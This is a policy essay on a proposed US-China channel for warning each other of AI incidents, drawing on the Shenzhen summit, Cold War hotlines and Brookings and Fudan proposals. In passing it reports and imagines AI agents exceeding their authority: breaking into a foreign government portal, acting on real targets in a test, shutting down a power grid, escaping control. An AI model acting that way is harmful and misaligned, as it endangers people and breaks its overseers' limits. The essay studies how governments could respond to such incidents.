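Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. A consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) thought both sides might prefer to start with something easier than AI, such as agricultural trade. After the meeting, Trump said he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). At the same summit, he opposed global rules that could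 control or stifle the technology. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks, but China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

The two presidents also issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin of Russia that day. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the legal immunity of state officials, and nuclear war. It promises talks on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI.

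The most substantial claim came a day later from Bessent, who told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, they have extended the Lima principle well beyond nuclear weapons. But Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. The first version would seem to rule out automatic fire, while the second would probably allow it. Without a published text, nobody outside the two governments can tell which version the presidents accepted.

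The outcome of the promised November exchange is also unclear. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, and neither is known to have published any results. They may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange, or met privately. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What would count as an incident

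Officials have described the incidents they want to report in at least three ways. The September texts refer only to SI or AI incidents. The American proposal in New York was about incidents related to national security. In November Bessent spoke of either government notifying the other of a serious incident involving "its" models. The choice of wording could decide whether anyone sends a warning, as these four cases suggest.

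| Case | Any AI incident | National security incident | Serious incident involving the sender's own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American company's agent breaks into a Chinese government portal and reads statistics | Yes | Probably | The United States reports it if the break-in counts as serious |
| Thieves copy the weights of a Chinese model, with no known harm yet | Probably | Probably | China reports it if a theft without victims counts as serious |
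| A chatbot makes sexualised images of real people in both countries | Yes | No | The chatbot's home country reports it if it considers the harm serious |
| A Chinese laboratory finds that an American model helps untrained people plan the production of a pathogen | Unclear, because nothing has happened yet | Probably | No, because the model is not Chinese |

The rule on a sender's own models would exclude the last case, country A's experiment with volunteers. The rule's advantage is that governments are easier to believe when they report their own country's failures. But it works only if the government knows about the failure, and no law required OpenAI to tell the US government about its agent in the Australian portal.

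The governments have not said who would answer a warning either. Bessent is the most visible American official, but he runs a finance ministry, which is an odd place to send a warning about a runaway agent. Wang notes that China has not publicly named his counterpart for the channel. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry assigns AI to the department that also handles nuclear weapons, while American responsibility is spread over several agencies.

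Nothing published describes what should happen after a warning. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack if the two lack common criteria for a warning and a shared understanding of the response. Even a minimal rule would go further than anything the two countries have announced. It might require the receiving government to acknowledge the message within an hour, and the sender to say whether anyone ordered the action and whether it has stopped.

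### What hotlines did in the Cold War

Lonergan regards the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary, non-binding steps that rivals take to reduce secrecy and make communication easier, in the hope of avoiding accidental conflict. They don't limit weapons, and they usually don't include inspections or penalties. For example, a country might notify a rival before a military exercise so that the rival doesn't mistake approaching tanks for an invasion.

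The best-known example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the two leaders could take hours to transmit, decode and translate. In June 1963 the governments agreed to install a direct line. It carried written messages rather than speech, which gave each side time to translate and think, and operators tested it every hour. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends that Washington and Beijing develop a similar "habit of talking".

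The line proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, American carriers sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was entering the war. Soviet ships could watch where the aircraft went, so Moscow did not have to rely much on Johnson's word.

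Leaders could also lie over the hotline. When Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan in 1979, President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them, even though they had just killed its head.

The hotline also began as only a communication channel. From then, the two countries took eight years to agree on a list of nuclear incidents they had to report, and 24 years to agree on offices for routine notices.

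| Question | Cold War answer | AI channel in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How do the capitals reach each other? | A direct line for written messages (1963) | A "communication channel" of unspecified form |
| What must they report? | Among other things, an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon (1971) | "Incidents", without a definition |
| What must the side with the problem do? | Try at once to make its weapon harmless or destroy it (1971) | Not published |
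| Who handles routine notices? | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, staffed day and night (agreed in 1987) | No office publicly named |

The 1971 agreement would adapt quite easily to AI. If a country's AI agent broke into foreign systems, its government would have to say so at once and have the agent stopped. It could stop the agent only if the developer still controlled the computers running it. If strangers were running a copy of a Chinese open-weight model in a third country, Beijing could warn and advise but could not shut the model down.

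AI is also harder to watch than aircraft. The Soviet navy could check Johnson's message, but a government can't easily see whether an AI agent acted on orders. Confidence-building measures for AI would therefore rely more on logs and other records that a developer could show to investigators afterwards.

### What the Brookings and Fudan authors propose

In September, shortly before Xi's visit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals meant to fill some of the gaps. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. The dialogue helps inform official talks.

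Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and communications systems or on strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under a hacker's control, and the country under attack might be unable to tell this from a deliberate strike. Her rule would also make a warning more informative, because if both governments kept to it, an attack that no human had started would have to be a fault or a crime.

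Jiang proposes red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, with further protections for energy, finance and health care. He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", since two countries could otherwise use the phrase for very different degrees of machine independence. He also proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, because one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to something suspicious, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A government could use the hotline to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

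The third message may be the most useful, because it is often the only one a government can honestly send in the first hour. Even after its investigation, the British institute could not be certain when the agent in its own test had understood that its targets were real. A government that had to wait for a full explanation would send its first message far too late.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The proposals concern military conflict much more than help with biological weapons or flaws in commercial models, so they would cover only some of the harms that governments' lists share. They are still more precise than the official texts, and Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting suggests a similar approach.

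### When nobody answers

The main evidence against hotlines with China comes from February 2023. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon tried to arrange a call with China's defence minister, but Chinese officials refused. AsiaOne reports that Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University cited the episode to question the value of the existing military hotline. She said junior Chinese officers have little freedom to act, and nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

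A hypothetical example shows why such delays would do more damage than just making the news late. An AI agent running on Chinese computers shuts down part of the American power grid, and officials in Washington think an accident and an attack are equally likely. A Chinese official may call within an hour to say it was an accident. After a real attack, Beijing makes this false call 20% of the time.

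| | Honest calls within an hour, after an accident | Chance of an accident if a call comes | Chance of an accident if nobody calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials can call at once | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Officials must wait for approval | 10% | 33% | 53% |

In the first row, a call is good evidence of an accident, because honest calls are four times as common as false ones. In the second row, honest calls are half as common as false ones. Attackers can prepare a lie in advance, while an accident takes honest officials by surprise and they have to ask permission to call. In that case, American officials would have reason to be more suspicious after a prompt reassurance than after an hour of silence.

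A standard first message could solve much of this problem if leaders authorised it beforehand. A duty officer could then say, without asking anyone, that the government has seen the event, has so far found no order for it and will report again in two hours. Regular tests and joint exercises would show whether officers do send it without asking.

The balloon episode is also a limited guide to AI incidents. The United States had already publicly accused China and shot down the balloon, so the call was part of a quarrel rather than a warning. China's defence ministry said afterwards the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. A Chinese government that had lost control of an AI agent would have much more reason to call. But an AI incident could easily become a similar quarrel if Washington accused Beijing first. Freeman's point about the chain of command would also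 still apply.

### Countries outside the channel

A working channel between the United States and China would benefit other countries. A war between them would harm everyone, and a warning that led an American or Chinese developer to fix a model would protect its users everywhere. Two governments can also agree on a form and a telephone number much faster than twenty could.

Countries outside a bilateral channel would not necessarily receive its warnings. If OpenAI had told Washington about the Australian portal in August, a channel between the US and China would not have alerted Australia. The two powers could also decide between themselves that an incident was minor, perhaps because neither wanted to disturb a trade deal, and other countries would have trouble disputing a decision they had not heard about. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London said of the Shenzhen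 declaration's clause on international courts, "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." Governments outside an AI channel may well feel the same.

Extending the channel to more countries pair by pair would soon become unmanageable. Twenty-four countries would need 276 lines to connect every pair, but only 24 to connect to a common office. A common office could also send everyone the same notice at once. As a first step, the two powers could promise that when a warning affects users in other countries, they will pass it on within, say, 72 hours, with the sensitive details removed.

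The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. All members can take part, so countries without large AI companies have a place to ask what the major powers are telling each other. But the Dialogue's mandate is to exchange experience and discuss cooperation on non-military AI. It can't order anyone to report an incident, and its mandate leaves out many of the hardest US-China questions because they are military.

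The G20 is smaller and includes both powers, along with India, Brazil, the European Union and other large economies. Britain takes over its presidency after the Miami summit. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published in December 2026, Chatham House argues for using that presidency. The G20 has some history of this kind of work. After the financial crisis, its leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which publishes the list of banks that need closer supervision. Britain also coordinates the Network and has a strong testing institute, so it could offer technical proposals as well as host the meetings.

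A G20 presidency lasts about a year. Because the group works by consensus, the American position makes binding rules very unlikely. Britain would probably do better to seek a list of national contacts and a common form for warnings, because Trump would find it harder to describe these as global regulation.

### Who could act on a warning

A warning is useful only if the recipient can act on it. In the World Internet Conference's study of 24 countries, fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had fairly stable reporting arrangements. If an international office alerted all 24, at least 17 would lack a stable system for handling the report. The study covers only arrangements, so even the best-prepared countries might be slow in a real emergency.

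China has one of the clearer domestic plans. The four stages of its emergency system, which the TC260 committee has adopted for AI, are prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. The national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, also mentions AI risks. China grades emergencies by severity, and the grade determines which level of government takes charge. A foreign warning could fit into the monitoring and warning stage if somebody translated it into a Chinese grade. If American officials called an incident "serious" and Chinese officials put it in the lowest of the four grades, a county government might be left in charge of the response.

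The United States relies more on its existing plans for cyberattacks. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told federal agencies to adapt their guides for responding to cyber incidents to cover AI as well. This makes sense for an agent that breaks into a network, but it is less helpful for a model that gives dangerous biological advice, because the people who would need to act are in hospitals and laboratories.

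In December 2026 Microsoft proposed that governments adopt shared categories of incident, name national contacts and hold joint exercises. Microsoft sells AI and computing services around the world, and one set of categories would be cheaper for it than dozens. None of the three measures would by itself stop a company from releasing a model, so they are only a minimum. That is no reason to reject them, since each addresses a question that the American and Chinese texts leave open.

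The exercises would probably be the most informative of the three. Officials in Washington and Beijing could spend an afternoon on an invented case, such as the stolen model that shuts down hospitals, and record how long each message took and who approved it. If the Chinese reply took nine hours or the American one went to the wrong agency, the officials would discover the problem and suffer only some embarrassment.

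### Sovereignty, secrecy and competition

The United States and China both object to outside control. Trump has rejected global AI rules, and his administration rejected even the amended health regulations. China argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and Wang writes that Beijing wants a reciprocal arrangement in which one side can't define a serious threat alone. As Lonergan describes it, the channel would meet many of these objections. It would not restrain either country's innovation or change the balance of power between them, and it has no means of enforcement. For the same reasons, it could not stop a dangerous release. Governments can have a warning system without giving up any authority, but they will still need domestic laws to act on the warnings.

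Secrecy is harder to deal with. If China reports that an American AI agent has entered one of its networks, it also reveals that it was watching that network and perhaps how well. An account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat the escape. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical information that does not expose sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could hinder even this. A first notice needs only the time, the kind of system affected, whether anyone authorised the action, and when the next message will come. A government that is using AI to spy on the other will either stay silent or lie, and a hotline can't prevent that.

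Competition gives both sides a reason to withhold information. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A company might fear that its report would reach a rival, or that a rival's government would raise false alarms to delay its next release. Bessent argues that an agreement on human involvement in military decisions has "nothing to do with competition". That is fair for accidents that could start a war, since neither country can profit from them, but it is less convincing for commercial models, where a warning can cost a company a lot of money.

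Recent experience is fairly encouraging. According to Wang, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies in early September of copying American models through distillation, and China still came to the talks later that month. Xiao argues for this kind of practical cooperation alongside competition. The two governments could begin by reporting incidents involving their own countries' models, since nobody can use those reports to smear a competitor. Findings about the other country's models would need a separate procedure, with a joint retest before either government tells anyone else.
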